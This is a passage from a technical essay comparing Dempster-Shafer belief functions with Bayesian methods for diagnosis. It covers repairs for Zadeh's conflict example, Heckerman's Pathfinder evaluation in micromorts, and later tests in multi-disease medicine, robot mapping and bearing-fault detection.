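Few experts could say whether a probability is 0.00001 or 0.001, but here that difference determines whether the tumour is the leading diagnosis or a remote possibility.

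Rolf Haenni replied to Zadeh in 2005 that the fault lies in the model of the situation, not in Dempster's rule. *Zadeh Example*, a worked guide to a software package for belief functions, develops this reply. Doctor A never considered concussion, so the guide limits his frame to meningitis and tumour. Doctor B's frame contains concussion and tumour. The guide then assumes that the patient has either the disease named by A or the one named by B. Dempster's rule puts 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion" and only 0.0001 on the tumour alone. The plausibility is 0.99 for meningitis, 0.99 for concussion and about 0.02 for the tumour.

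*DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original one open. This is true, but the original leaves little to solve. The tumour is the correct answer if the zeros are meant literally, and otherwise the model has to change. The guide's change has a drawback. It assumes only that at least one doctor is right, so two doctors who partly agreed would not strengthen each other's conclusions as they do under Dempster's rule.

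In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013; written in the mid-1980s) question whether rescaling is valid at all. They picture a table with one row for each individual and one column for each source. The mass a source assigns to a set of answers is the fraction of rows in which it gives that set. Two sources are combinable only if some table matches both sources' masses and the two entries in every row overlap. No such table exists for the two doctors, because 99 per cent of the rows would have "meningitis" in the first column, and no entry in the second column could overlap with it.

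This test is too strict for a diagnostic program, whose purpose is to combine findings that favor different diagnoses. Zadeh and Ralescu also reject a milder conflict, in which one source gives two exclusive answers 2/3 and 1/3 and the other gives them 1/3 and 2/3. When all the masses are on single diagnoses, the two entries in a row overlap only if they are identical, so both sources must give the same probabilities. F1 and F2 in the original running case would fail the test, because d1 has a probability of 0.741 based on F1 alone and 0.349 based on F2 alone. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, responds with a different kind of table, in which masses are conditional distributions, and argues that Zadeh's restriction does not affect Dempster's rule there.

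### Replacing the zeros

The simplest repair is to replace each zero with a small positive floor. With a floor of 0.01 in the three-finding case, the products are 0.0012, 0.0006 and 0.0007, and the probabilities of d1, d2 and d3 are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.28. The size of the floor doesn't affect these probabilities, because each diagnosis has exactly one zero, so the floor appears once in every product and cancels when the products are normalized.

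The floor does matter when the diagnoses have different numbers of zeros. Suppose the patient also shows F5, a finding that the expert has never seen with d1 but that occurs in half of the patients with d2 and half of those with d3. The table gives the probability of d1.

| Findings | Floor 0.1 | Floor 0.01 | Floor 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and F2 | 0.845 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| F1, F2 and F3 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
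| F1, F2, F3 and F5 | 0.156 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Using a single floor also treats every "never" as equally doubtful. If the expert decides that F3 occurs in one in 1,000 patients with d1, while the other two exclusions should be one in 100, the probabilities of d1, d2 and d3 become 0.085, 0.423 and 0.493. The program now ranks d3 first and d1 last. It is therefore better to ask the expert again about the few zeros that matter for this patient than to rely on the floor.

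Setting the floor too high can also cause errors. Pathfinder's smallest probabilities were around one in a million. Raising them to 0.01 would make the corresponding findings about ten thousand times too common, and a disease that such a finding had almost ruled out could return to the top of the list.

It is better to base the floor on how often pathologists misread a feature, because the program receives only a report of F3. If pathologists wrongly report F3 in 2 per cent of the patients who lack it, the probability of that report under d1 is 0.02, even if F3 never occurs with d1. This method also works for diseases whose definition excludes a feature, where the expert's zero should stay.

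Where records exist, the program can smooth its probabilities by adding a few imaginary patients to the real counts. A common rule for a yes-or-no finding adds one patient with the finding and one without. Suppose the likelihoods in the example come from 1,000 patients, of whom 500 had d1, 300 had d2 and 200 had d3. The zeros become 1/502, 1/302 and 1/202, and the three diagnoses get 0.305, 0.254 and 0.441. Diagnosis d3 now leads because never seeing a finding in 200 patients is weaker evidence than never seeing it in 500. Heckerman and colleagues mention that a Bayesian system can update an expert's probabilities as data arrive, so real patients would gradually replace the imaginary ones. But for the rarest of 60 diseases, the imaginary patients may outnumber the real ones for years.

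None of these repairs helps if the true disease is missing from the list, because they still divide a total probability of 1 among the wrong diagnoses. An entry for "other disease" can receive some of that probability. Jaynes's widget inspector had a similar entry, the hypothesis that the machine was broken. It started at one in a million, and the evidence eventually made it the leading explanation.

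It is hard to choose likelihoods for a disease that nobody has identified. Suppose "other disease" has a prior of 0.01 and produces each of the three findings half the time. If the expert's zeros remain, it gets a probability of 1, because every listed disease has a probability of zero. With a floor of 0.01 for the listed diseases it gets 0.336, and with a floor of 0.001 it gets 0.835. A builder who uses both repairs has to choose the numbers together, since their ratio determines whether the program attributes the findings to a listed disease that the expert wrongly ruled out or to a disease missing from the list.

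### Doubting the sources

*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes several repairs for belief functions, including discounting a source before combining it with others. The program multiplies each of the source's masses by the source's reliability and assigns the remaining mass to the full list of diagnoses. For Zadeh's doctors, a very small discount is enough.

| Doubt about each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Full list |
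|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10 per cent | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |

With 1 per cent doubt, it is much more likely that one doctor is unreliable than that both are right and the patient has the disease they both consider improbable. A Bayesian can also discount, by allowing a 1 per cent chance that each doctor's opinion carries no information. With equal priors, this gives the tumour a probability of about 2 per cent. Discounting is the most convincing repair for this example because it makes explicit the doubt readers already have about the doctors. It still needs a reliability estimate for each source, preferably based on the source's past errors.

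Ronald Yager proposed another repair, which moves the conflicting mass to the full list and so treats conflict as a lack of information. With Zadeh's numbers, this leaves 0.9999 on the full list and 0.0001 on the tumour. The rule removes the false certainty but also discards nearly everything the doctors said. Both thought a tumour improbable, yet its plausibility is now 1. If the program divides the uncommitted mass equally among the diagnoses to reach a decision, the tumour comes first by a tiny margin.

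The mass can also stay on the empty set. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, describe this as the usual way of combining evidence in Smets's transferable belief model. Leaving the mass there keeps the conflict visible, though it does not choose a diagnosis any better. In an example from *An Introduction to the DSm Theory*, Dempster's rule gives one hypothesis a mass of 1, while the version without rescaling gives it 0.28 and leaves 0.72 on the empty set. For the patient with F1, F2 and F3, all the mass would be on the empty set, so the program would at least have a defined output.

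### A conflict alarm

Defenders of Dempster's rule often say that the user should check the conflict before trusting the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples* accepts this but objects that no theory specifies how much conflict is too much. The objection is sound, because a fixed limit would eventually flag ordinary patients with many findings. With the generalized Bayesian theorem, F1 and F2 in the original running case put a mass of 0.549 on the empty set, although d1 explains both findings well, and every further finding with likelihoods below 1 adds to this mass.

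A more useful alarm compares how often the findings occur together and how often they would do so if they were unrelated. In the original running case, F1 and F2 occur together in 20 per cent of patients, against 23 per cent if they were unrelated, so there is no cause for concern. In the three-finding case with a floor of 0.01, the program calculates that all three findings occur together in 0.25 per cent of patients, against 3.9 per cent if they were unrelated. This difference, a factor of about sixteen, suggests that something is wrong even though no probability is zero. The builder still has to choose a limit, but can test it on cases with known diagnoses.

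When every diagnosis gets zero, the program can help the pathologist decide which findings to recheck by removing one finding at a time and checking which diagnoses become possible again. Removing F3 leaves d1, removing F2 leaves d2, and removing F1 leaves d3. If F3 is by far the easiest of the three to misread, d1 deserves the most attention, and rechecking the slide for F3 takes very little effort. Intellipath, the commercial version of Pathfinder, could help with this step because it came with a videodisc of images showing typical and unusual examples of each feature.

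If the second look confirms all three findings, the remaining explanations are that a finding was wrongly marked "never" for a disease, that the disease is missing from the list, or that the node contains two diseases. The pathologist cannot use the program's numbers to tell which explanation is right, because the program calculates them on the assumption that none of these has happened. The pathologist should then send the slides to a specialist.

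## The Pathfinder experiment: the three methods on the same cases

The Pathfinder team's first comparison of the methods was informal. Nathwani had been running cases through the naive Dempster-Shafer version and was satisfied with its diagnoses. The team then switched the program to simple Bayes without telling him. After several cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" His reaction conflicted with a claim Heckerman had heard from at least one researcher at each of the first three workshops on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, that the choice of method has no significant effect on the performance of a large, real-world system. Heckerman tested that claim formally in 1988.

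The tested version of Pathfinder covered 51 diseases: 24 benign diseases, 9 Hodgkin's lymphomas and 18 other lymphomas. It had more than 100 features that a pathologist can see under a microscope and more than 30 from other sources, such as laboratory tests. All three methods used the same priors and the same frequencies from Nathwani, so no method had better information than another.

### The cases

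Heckerman drew 26 cases at random, no two with the same diagnosis, from a library of cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. All were more than four months old, so Nathwani was less likely to remember them.

The condition spread the test over about half of the program's diseases, but it also favoured rare ones. Nathwani judged 70 per cent of the cases harder than average, and half had more flaws than usual, such as tears and poor preservation. To correct for the rare diagnoses, Heckerman weighted each result by how common the patient's true disease is. One case of a common disease could therefore count for more than several cases of rare diseases, so the averages may depend heavily on a few patients.

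A pathology resident examined the slides and entered every salient feature. Nathwani could not do this himself, because he would have seen things on the slides that were never entered for the three methods. A resident's skill was also close to that of the pathologists who would use the program. Heckerman hid the program's usual recommendations about what to look for next, so that their quality would not affect the comparison. The experiment therefore did not test whether a method that produced poor probabilities would also have given poor recommendations.

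### The harm of a wrong diagnosis

A count of correct diagnoses treats all errors alike, although some are far worse than others. If a viral infection is misdiagnosed as cat-scratch disease, the patient takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks, but if Hodgkin's disease is misdiagnosed as a viral infection, the patient goes untreated. According to Heckerman, treatment at the time cured 90 per cent of Hodgkin's patients if it began promptly, but fewer than 20 per cent if it began only after major symptoms appeared.

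To compare such different harms, Heckerman measured both in micromorts. For a serious error, the team asked Nathwani to imagine that he had the disease and had received the wrong diagnosis. They then asked him to consider a magic pill that would cure him with probability 1 − p and kill him, immediately and painlessly, with probability p (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989, *Update on the Pathfinder Project*). The team measured the harm as the value of p at which he had no preference between taking the pill and staying as he was. For a minor error, he said how much he would pay to avoid it, and the team converted the dollars into micromorts.

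The conversion used a model by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. In this model, the price of accepting a risk of death is proportional to the risk only when the risk is small, typically below 1 in 1,000, and above some level of risk no sum is enough. If the price were always proportional, someone who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would accept certain death for $10 million. Nathwani answered questions about risks from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. Most of these were above the proportional range, but his answers still fitted a constant rate to within a factor of two. The 1988 paper gives his rate as $10 per micromort, while the team's later articles give $20. The difference has little effect on the results because it changes only the minor harms. For example, he would have paid $100 to avoid the unnecessary antibiotics, which is 10 micromorts at the first rate and 5 at the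 second.

With 51 diseases, there are 2,601 combinations of a true disease and a diagnosis. Nathwani reduced the number to 676 by grouping diseases with the same treatment and prognosis into 26 sets. All nine types of Hodgkin's disease, for example, formed one set. He ranked the diseases by how bad it would be to have each one and receive the correct diagnosis, and then gave each a number. Choosing the numbers made him change the ranking considerably, and about halfway through he remarked, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" For each wrong diagnosis, he started with the number for the most similar combination he had already judged and adjusted it. The process took about 20 hours, with help from two people trained in decision analysis.

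Nathwani's first answers reflected an expert's concerns as well as a patient's. Experts like to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment, because this helps research. They also find errors embarrassing and worry about being sued. Heckerman asked him to ignore these concerns and answer as if he were the patient, though Heckerman thought a clinician might know typical patients' preferences better.

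### Calculating the loss

Nathwani's own probabilities for the diseases, combined with these harms, determined the best diagnosis in each case. Suppose he gave a patient a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease. The harms in this example are invented, but those for Hodgkin's disease roughly match the cure rates above.

| Patient's disease | Harm if diagnosed as mononucleosis | Harm if diagnosed as Hodgkin's disease |
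|---|---|---|
| Mononucleosis (0.9) | 0 | 50,000 |
| Hodgkin's disease (0.1) | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected harm | 80,000 | 55,000 |

Hodgkin's disease is the better diagnosis in this example, even though it is much less probable, because missing it is so dangerous. A method that chose mononucleosis would have a loss of 80,000 − 55,000 = 25,000 micromorts. In general,

loss = the sum over all diseases d of P(d) × [H(d, method's diagnosis) − H(d, gold-standard diagnosis)],

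where P(d) is Nathwani's probability for the disease and H is the harm of having d and receiving the diagnosis named. The loss is zero when the two diagnoses are the same, and it can never be negative.

For each of the three methods, Heckerman took the disease with the highest number as the diagnosis. For simple Bayes, he also tried choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility, the rule he had applied to Nathwani's probabilities. He did not try this rule with the other two methods because their outputs were not proper probabilities.

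Nathwani assigned probabilities to the diseases twice. He first worked from a sheet with the resident's findings and the list of diseases. Heckerman calls these probabilities the *descriptive gold standard* because they represent the expert's unaided reasoning. Nathwani then received a second sheet that also showed the outputs of the three methods, in random order. He rated each output from 0 to 10 for how accurately it reflected his beliefs, and stated his own probabilities again. Heckerman calls this second set the *informed gold standard*, and he hoped the outputs would remind Nathwani of rare diseases he had overlooked.

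The main results use the informed gold standard, which could inflate a method's score if Nathwani found its output persuasive and moved his own probabilities towards it. But the outputs seem to have influenced him very little. Judged by his second set of probabilities, the diagnoses based on his first set had an average loss of only 84 micromorts, which was not significantly different from zero.

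Heckerman knew the patients' true diseases, since he used them to weight the cases, but he did not score the methods against them. He wanted to reward good decisions, which can turn out badly by chance. His 1991 book gives an example where the findings justify a probability of 0.7 for Hodgkin's disease and 0.3 for mononucleosis, and the patient turns out to have mononucleosis. A method that gave exactly these probabilities would score worse against the true disease than one that wrongly favoured mononucleosis. Such chance effects average out over many cases, but 24 may be too few.

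### The results

Heckerman excluded two cases, which left 24.

| Method | Mean rating | Agreement with gold-standard diagnosis | Mean loss in micromorts | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes, highest expected utility | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 811 | 4,079 |
| Simple Bayes, most probable disease | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 | 4,078 |
| Odds-likelihood updating | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 | 4,078 |
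| Naive Dempster-Shafer method | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 | 19,101 |

The naive Dempster-Shafer method did much worse than the others on both measures. Its average loss was almost 10,000 micromorts higher than that of simple Bayes (p = 0.004), which is equivalent to about a 1 per cent chance of death. It made 12 errors where simple Bayes made 7, but its average loss was almost 13 times as high, so its errors must have been more serious or have fallen on more common diseases.

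The size of the loss is uncertain. Even if all 24 cases had carried equal weight, the true average could be from about 3,000 to 18,000 micromorts, given a mean of 10,587 and so large a standard deviation. The simple-Bayes average also depends on a few bad errors. A standard deviation of 4,078 around a mean of 831 requires at least one misdiagnosis with a loss of roughly 20,000 micromorts.

Most of the harm to these patients came from their diseases. Even with the gold-standard diagnosis, the average patient was as badly off as someone facing a 20 per cent chance of immediate, painless death. Diagnostic errors accounted for about 0.4 per cent of the total harm with simple Bayes and about 5 per cent with the naive Dempster-Shafer method.

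Choosing by expected utility saved only 20 micromorts per patient. Heckerman gives several reasons. The resident had entered all the salient features, so little doubt usually remained. In 20 of the 24 cases, simple Bayes put at least 95 per cent of the probability on diseases with the same treatment and prognosis. The harms also rarely made an improbable disease the best diagnosis, unlike in the invented example above. A pathologist who had entered only two or three features might have gained more from the rule.

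### Why the ratings and the losses differ

Simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating had the same average loss, standard deviation and number of agreements. They probably gave the same diagnosis in every case, or at least diagnoses with the same consequences. Yet Nathwani rated simple Bayes more than a point higher.

The loss depends only on the diagnosis, while the rating depends on the whole list of probabilities. If one method gives a disease 0.95 and another gives it 0.60, both lead to the same diagnosis and the same loss, but an expert who is nearly certain will prefer 0.95. Heckerman adds that experts are very sensitive to diagnostic errors, whether or not these matter to the patient, because their professional reputation is at stake. The ratings were also much quicker to collect, at less than a minute per case, but a one-point difference on a ten-point scale does not show whether anyone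 would be harmed.

In practice, both measures are relevant to Pathfinder. Heckerman and colleagues had the program show pathologists the probabilities rather than recommend a diagnosis, because its choice could change significantly when they replaced one patient's preferences with another's. A pathologist who sees a probability of 0.60 might order an expensive test that 0.95 would have made unnecessary, and the loss measure would not include the cost of that test. The losses in micromorts also depend on preferences, so they could be quite different for a patient who did not share Nathwani's.

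The evidence that simple Bayes gives better probabilities than odds-likelihood updating is suggestive but not strong. Heckerman calls the difference in ratings significant at the 0.07 level, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. He tested the two sets of ratings as if they came from different cases, although Nathwani rated both methods on the same ones. Counting how often Nathwani preferred each method would make use of the pairing. He preferred odds-likelihood updating in 5 of the 24 cases. If he preferred simple Bayes in the other 19, a split that uneven would arise by chance only 0.7 per cent of the time. But Heckerman does not report the number of ties, and with six ties the figure would be about 10 per cent.

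Heckerman attributes the five exceptions to related features that the team had not merged. He suggests that double counting made simple Bayes too confident in these cases, while the washout effect partly hid the same error in odds-likelihood updating.

Later summaries of the experiment claim more than these results support. The 1992 article reports that simple Bayes diagnosed more accurately than the certainty-factor model. But the experiment tested odds-likelihood updating, which is closely related to that model but uses the priors that MYCIN left out, and its diagnoses were as good as those of simple Bayes. The results are mixed on the workshop dispute. The naive Dempster-Shafer method shows that a poor method can do serious damage in a large system, but the choice between the other two made no measurable difference to the patient.

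### The rating of 0.03

A rating of almost zero is surprising for a method that chose the gold-standard diagnosis in half of the cases and had once satisfied the same expert. Heckerman does not report the probabilities that Nathwani saw, but the method's formula may explain the rating.

Suppose that all 51 diseases are equally common and that each finding, taken alone, gives the right disease a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.016. After 20 such findings, simple Bayes gives the right disease a probability of almost 1. The naive Dempster-Shafer method gives it a belief of 0.988, but also gives each of the 50 wrong diseases 0.276. After rescaling, the right disease has only 0.067, and the wrong ones share the remaining 0.933. The right disease still ranks first, so the diagnosis is correct, but the probabilities are almost useless.

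With three of these findings instead of 20, the right disease would have had a share of 0.171, so its share falls as the evidence for it grows. This may partly explain why the method had seemed acceptable earlier, since a pathologist in an ordinary session starts with a few features, whereas the resident entered all the salient ones.

If one method's column spread its numbers over dozens of diseases in every case, Nathwani could probably identify it despite the rescaling and the random order. His ratings of that method were therefore probably not blind. The loss measure is less affected, because it depends on the diagnoses and on Nathwani's own probabilities, which hardly changed after he saw the outputs.

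### The two excluded cases

In both of the excluded cases, simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating gave every disease a probability of zero. Nathwani also found the resident's findings in these cases confusing. That is a reasonable ground for excluding the cases, because an expert who can't make sense of the findings can't provide a reliable gold standard. But the exclusion also removed the two worst failures of the methods that performed better.

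If the two cases count as failures, simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating agree with the gold standard in 17 of 26 cases, or 65 per cent instead of 71. The naive Dempster-Shafer method always gives some disease a positive number, but Heckerman does not report its results for these two cases. If it had been right in both, it would have agreed with the gold standard in 14 of 26 cases, three fewer than the other methods instead of five.

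The effect on the average loss is harder to estimate because the weights of the two cases are unknown. If they had carried average weight, the loss in each would have had to be about 117,000 micromorts higher under simple Bayes than under naive Dempster-Shafer for the two methods' averages to be equal. Missing a case of Hodgkin's disease could cause a loss that large. However, a pathologist who sees a list of zeros will probably recheck the slide or refer the case, so the likely result is a delay rather than a missed disease. Excluding the two cases therefore makes simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating look more reliable than they were, but it probably did not change which method came last.

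### One expert in every role

Nathwani supplied the probabilities, the utilities, the ratings and the gold standard. The experiment therefore measured how well each method reproduced his conclusions from his own numbers. As in the later test of the belief network, no method could score higher by improving on his judgement. Heckerman and colleagues mention that physicians often overlook how common a disease is. If Nathwani sometimes did this, a program that used the priors correctly would have appeared to make an error.

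For the same reason, Heckerman may be wrong to treat the 811 micromorts as the most that Pathfinder could gain from better probabilities or a better treatment of related features. The figure is an upper limit only if nobody could improve on Nathwani's diagnoses from the same findings.

In a separate dispute, some researchers had defended certainty factors and belief functions because they might describe human reasoning better than probability does. Agreement with the expert is the right measure for that claim, and Heckerman and colleagues point out that, of the methods they tested, simple Bayes came closest to the expert's judgement. However, this evidence comes from one expert, who had already worked with the simple-Bayes version and liked it.

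Nathwani wrongly set some probabilities for epithelioid clusters to zero, and Heckerman and Nathwani blame these errors for poor results in many of the 1988 cases. The errors could eliminate the true disease under simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating. They did not affect the naive Dempster-Shafer method, which still came last. With more careful probabilities, it might have trailed the other two methods by more.

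The later comparison of simple Bayes with a belief network is not an independent check, because it relied on the same expert. *The empirical accuracy of uncertain inference models* describes a different design, which tests each method on problems constructed to have known answers. This design does not depend on an expert's opinion, but artificial problems may lack the misread features and related findings of real cases.

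### What the result means for belief functions

Heckerman calls the naive Dempster-Shafer method "fraught with difficulties". The experiment shows that its two main faults, ignoring evidence against a disease and counting the priors repeatedly, are together serious enough to harm patients. Heckerman did not test a version with only one fault corrected, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much damage each one did.

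The experiment cannot show that belief functions in general give worse diagnoses than probabilities. If the team had corrected the two faults, its separate frames would have matched odds-likelihood updating, which had a rating of 7.33 and a loss of 831 micromorts. Smets's generalized Bayesian theorem on a single frame would have matched simple Bayes, which had a rating of 8.52.

Nathwani supplied complete priors and likelihoods, so the experiment did not test how well belief functions handle ignorance or evidence for a whole group of diseases. A fair test would include diseases with unknown priors and findings that point only to a group. The expert would state the masses directly, and the Bayesian version would have to fill the gaps with assumed probabilities. Pathologists who had not supplied any of the numbers would provide the gold standard.

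## Comparisons in other domains and with learned models

Pathfinder's assumption of one disease per lymph node does not suit general internal medicine, where patients often have several diseases at once. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013; first presented in 1993) tested how well the Bayesian methods diagnose such patients. It used QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of the successor to INTERNIST-1, with 40,000 links between 600 diseases and 4,000 findings.

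The 20 test cases came from clinical conferences published in the *American Journal of Medicine*, which feature difficult patients. Each case listed between 18 and 51 findings that were present and up to 24 that were absent. Autopsies had established the true diagnoses. Nine patients had a single disorder, and the other eleven had two to five.

### Patients with several diseases

Heckerman and Shwe compared three models. Simple Bayes assumed that each patient had exactly one disease. Odds-likelihood updating, which they called multimembership Bayes, calculated the probability of each disease separately. Heckerman had rescaled such probabilities to sum to 1 for Pathfinder, but he and Shwe did not, because diseases can occur together. The third model was a noisy-OR network, in which each disease present has its own chance of causing a finding.

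An invented example shows how the models differ. Suppose diseases A and B each affect 1 per cent of patients, independently. Each disease causes certain findings with probability 0.8, and each finding also has a 1 per cent chance of appearing without either disease. The table gives the probability of A, which is the same as that of B.

| Findings present | Simple Bayes | Odds-likelihood updating | Noisy-OR |
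|---|---|---|---|
| Three that either disease can cause | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.504 |
| Three that only A can cause and three that only B can cause | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first row, one disease is enough to explain all three findings, so the patient probably has A or B but not both. Odds-likelihood updating counts the findings in full toward each disease, so it makes both almost certain. In the second row, the patient almost certainly has both diseases, but simple Bayes has to divide a total probability of 1 between them. Only the noisy-OR network handles both patients correctly.

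The same errors were much larger in the real cases. The patient in case 1 had four disorders and 51 positive findings. Odds-likelihood updating gave probabilities above 0.5 to 43 of the 50 diseases that the noisy-OR network ranked highest. The network gave only five diseases a probability above 0.5, and simple Bayes gave none. Heckerman and Shwe had expected errors in these directions but were surprised by their size.

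The researchers calculated the numbers for all three models from the same set of probabilities, so the comparison separates the models' assumptions from their inputs well. They judged the noisy-OR network closest to the autopsy diagnoses overall, but they relied on charts of the individual cases and did not calculate an overall score, so the size of its advantage is unclear. In some cases with a single disorder, simple Bayes agreed better with the autopsy.

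The noisy-OR network also ranked the true disease 74th, 116th and 212th in three cases. Each of these patients had only one disorder, so the difficulty of diagnosing several diseases at once does not explain the poor rankings. The network's probabilities may have been wrong, or the findings may have pointed to another disease. An autopsy cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it shows which disease the patient had but not how probable the findings made it.

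The study did not include belief functions. Pathfinder's naive Dempster-Shafer method would probably have had the same problem as odds-likelihood updating, since it also gave each disease a separate frame and counted one finding in full as evidence for each of several diseases. A single frame for all combinations of 600 diseases would avoid this, but it would need 2^600 elements.

### Tests against known probabilities

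Yadrick and colleagues avoided an uncertain gold standard by using made-up probabilities. For each of their small problems, a computer filled a table with the probabilities of all eight combinations of two pieces of evidence and a conclusion. They calculated PROSPECTOR's inputs from the table and compared its answers with the correct ones. Since the inputs were exact, any error had to come from PROSPECTOR's rules.

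The average errors were small, but one of the examples shows why an average can mislead. The conclusion has a prior of 0.5. Its probability is 0.1 if neither piece of evidence is present, 0.5 if one is, and 0.9 if both are. Each piece of evidence is present half the time, so finding one of them raises the probability to 0.7 and multiplies the odds by 2.33. Finding both multiplies the odds by 2.33 twice, which gives a probability of 0.845 instead of 0.9. This error of 0.055 is more than five times the average for the problem. It occurs when the user is certain about both pieces of evidence, and users probably give certain answers more often than doubtful ones.

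The test understated PROSPECTOR's errors because the researchers excluded most of the random problems, including many that it handled very badly. The exact calculation is a standard of accuracy but is impractical, because it needs the probability of every combination of evidence, which an expert could not supply for dozens of findings.

The same group also tested the methods with numbers supplied by people. In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (2013; first presented in 1989), Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues trained volunteers on a simple invented problem, then randomly assigned them to build an expert system using one of six methods. Systems built with PROSPECTOR's method or with EMYCIN, a general-purpose version of MYCIN, were significantly less accurate on certain types of problem than those built with the other methods, which included Dempster-Shafer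 theory and a simplified form of probability.

This result differs from that of the experiment with coloured blocks, where the MYCIN systems did well on single findings. Both experiments tested a rule together with people's ability to supply its numbers, so changing the task or the wording of the questions could change how the methods rank.

### A robot's map

Robots provide a cleaner test of Dempster's rule because a sensor can supply thousands of readings in a standard form. A robot with a laser scanner divides the floor into small squares and decides whether each is occupied or free, which is a yes-or-no diagnosis with many findings. The usual program multiplies the odds for each square by a factor for each reading. A belief-function program assigns masses to "occupied", "free" and "either", and combines the readings by Dempster's rule.

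Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, found that the choice of masses could decide which method performed better. In their first simulation, with three robots, they set the masses and the Bayesian probabilities separately. The boundaries between occupied and free space were 12 per cent sharper on the belief-function maps than on the Bayesian ones. They then matched the inputs so that a single reading gave the same probability under both methods. Neither combination rule had changed, but the belief-function boundaries were now 22 per cent less sharp than the Bayesian ones, or 29 per cent less sharp with a noisier sensor.

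With matched inputs, the Bayesian program also classified slightly more squares correctly.

| Test | Bayesian | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one robot | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Simulation, three robots | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Real scans of an office | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| Real scans of a university building | 96.0% | 95.1% |

The simulated results are averages over 15 runs. The Bayesian program did better in every run, but the differences had little practical effect. When the researchers used maps from both methods to plan 500 routes, each method succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time.

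The matching probably caused most of the remaining difference. Berlenko and Krinkin used the pignistic transformation, which divides uncommitted mass equally. In the Bayesian program, an "occupied" reading multiplies the odds by 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.881. The matched belief function puts 0.762 on "occupied" and leaves 0.238 uncommitted, and adding half of the 0.238 gives a pignistic probability of 0.881. But when Dempster's rule combines this belief function with other evidence, it multiplies the odds by only 1 / 0.238, or 4.2. After two "occupied" readings, the Bayesian probability is therefore 0.982 and the pignistic probability is 0.972.

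Berlenko and Krinkin attribute the Bayesian advantage mainly to how Dempster's rule rescales after conflict. That cannot explain this example, because two readings that agree produce no conflict. The plausibility transformation gives a better match, with a mass of 0.865 that multiplies the odds by the full 7.4. When Berlenko and Krinkin matched the inputs this way in the single-robot simulation, the two methods' accuracy differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. They did not repeat this check with several robots or real scans, but the result suggests that the choice of masses matters far more here than the choice of rule.

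The study did not test whether the gap between belief and plausibility could help a robot move more safely. Berlenko and Krinkin did prove that the uncommitted mass in a square falls with every informative reading, even one that contradicts earlier readings. A small uncommitted mass therefore shows that the robot has collected evidence about the square, but not that the evidence agrees. This limits the proposed use of uncommitted mass to detect moving objects from contradictory readings.

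### Faulty bearings

In some comparisons, Dempster-Shafer theory gets credit for a result that simple Bayes would also have produced. Makrouf, Zegrari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Decision-Level Fusion Strategies*, recorded vibrations from two bearings on a laboratory machine that was either healthy or had one of six faults. Each sensor supplied 3,780 signals, 540 for each of the seven conditions, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing. They trained a separate neural network on each sensor's signals and compared six ways of combining the networks' probabilities.

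With clean signals, every method was right more than 99.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers added equally strong noise to the test signals, Dempster's rule was right 67.5 per cent of the time, against 53.8 per cent for the better single network. With still more noise, it was right 45.5 per cent of the time, against 40.5 per cent for the next-best method, a weighted average of the two networks.

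The researchers used the networks' probabilities as masses and put no mass on groups of faults or on the full list. Dempster's rule then multiplies the two probabilities for each fault and rescales the products. Since the training data contained equal numbers of signals for each condition, this is simple Bayes with equal priors. The study included no method called simple Bayes, so its results show that multiplying probabilities worked better than averaging them, but they cannot show that belief functions work better than Bayes.

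Multiplying and averaging can favour different faults. Suppose one network gives a ball fault 0.90 and an inner-race fault 0.09, while the other gives them 0.02 and 0.60. The average favours the ball fault, by 0.46 to 0.345. The product favours the inner-race fault, by 0.054 to 0.018, because the second network gives the ball fault only 0.02. This helps if the second network is reliable. In one of the study's cases, the second network identified the fault correctly, but the combination was wrong because the first network disagreed strongly, with a conflict of 0.92.

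The advantage over averaging was also small at moderate noise. With noise at about a third of the signal's power, Dempster's rule was right and the weighted average wrong on 369 short segments of signal, while the reverse was true on 163. The test signals contained about 112,600 segments, so the difference was roughly 0.2 percentage points. Another method, a program that learned how to combine the networks, was at a disadvantage because Makrouf and colleagues trained it only on clean signals and then tested it on noisy ones.

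A fairer test of belief functions would leave some mass uncommitted when a network's output is uncertain and compare the result with a Bayesian program that also allows for unreliable networks. Verbert and colleagues' railway case left mass uncommitted where the experts' knowledge had gaps, but it could not show which method was more accurate.

### Learning masses from past cases

Many newer systems learn their masses from cases with known diagnoses instead of taking them from an expert. One of the simplest, which Thierry Denœux proposed in 1995, finds the past patients most similar to the new one. Each past patient provides evidence that assigns some mass to that patient's diagnosis and the rest to the full list of possible diagnoses. The more similar the patient, the larger the mass on the diagnosis. Dempster's rule then combines the evidence from these patients.

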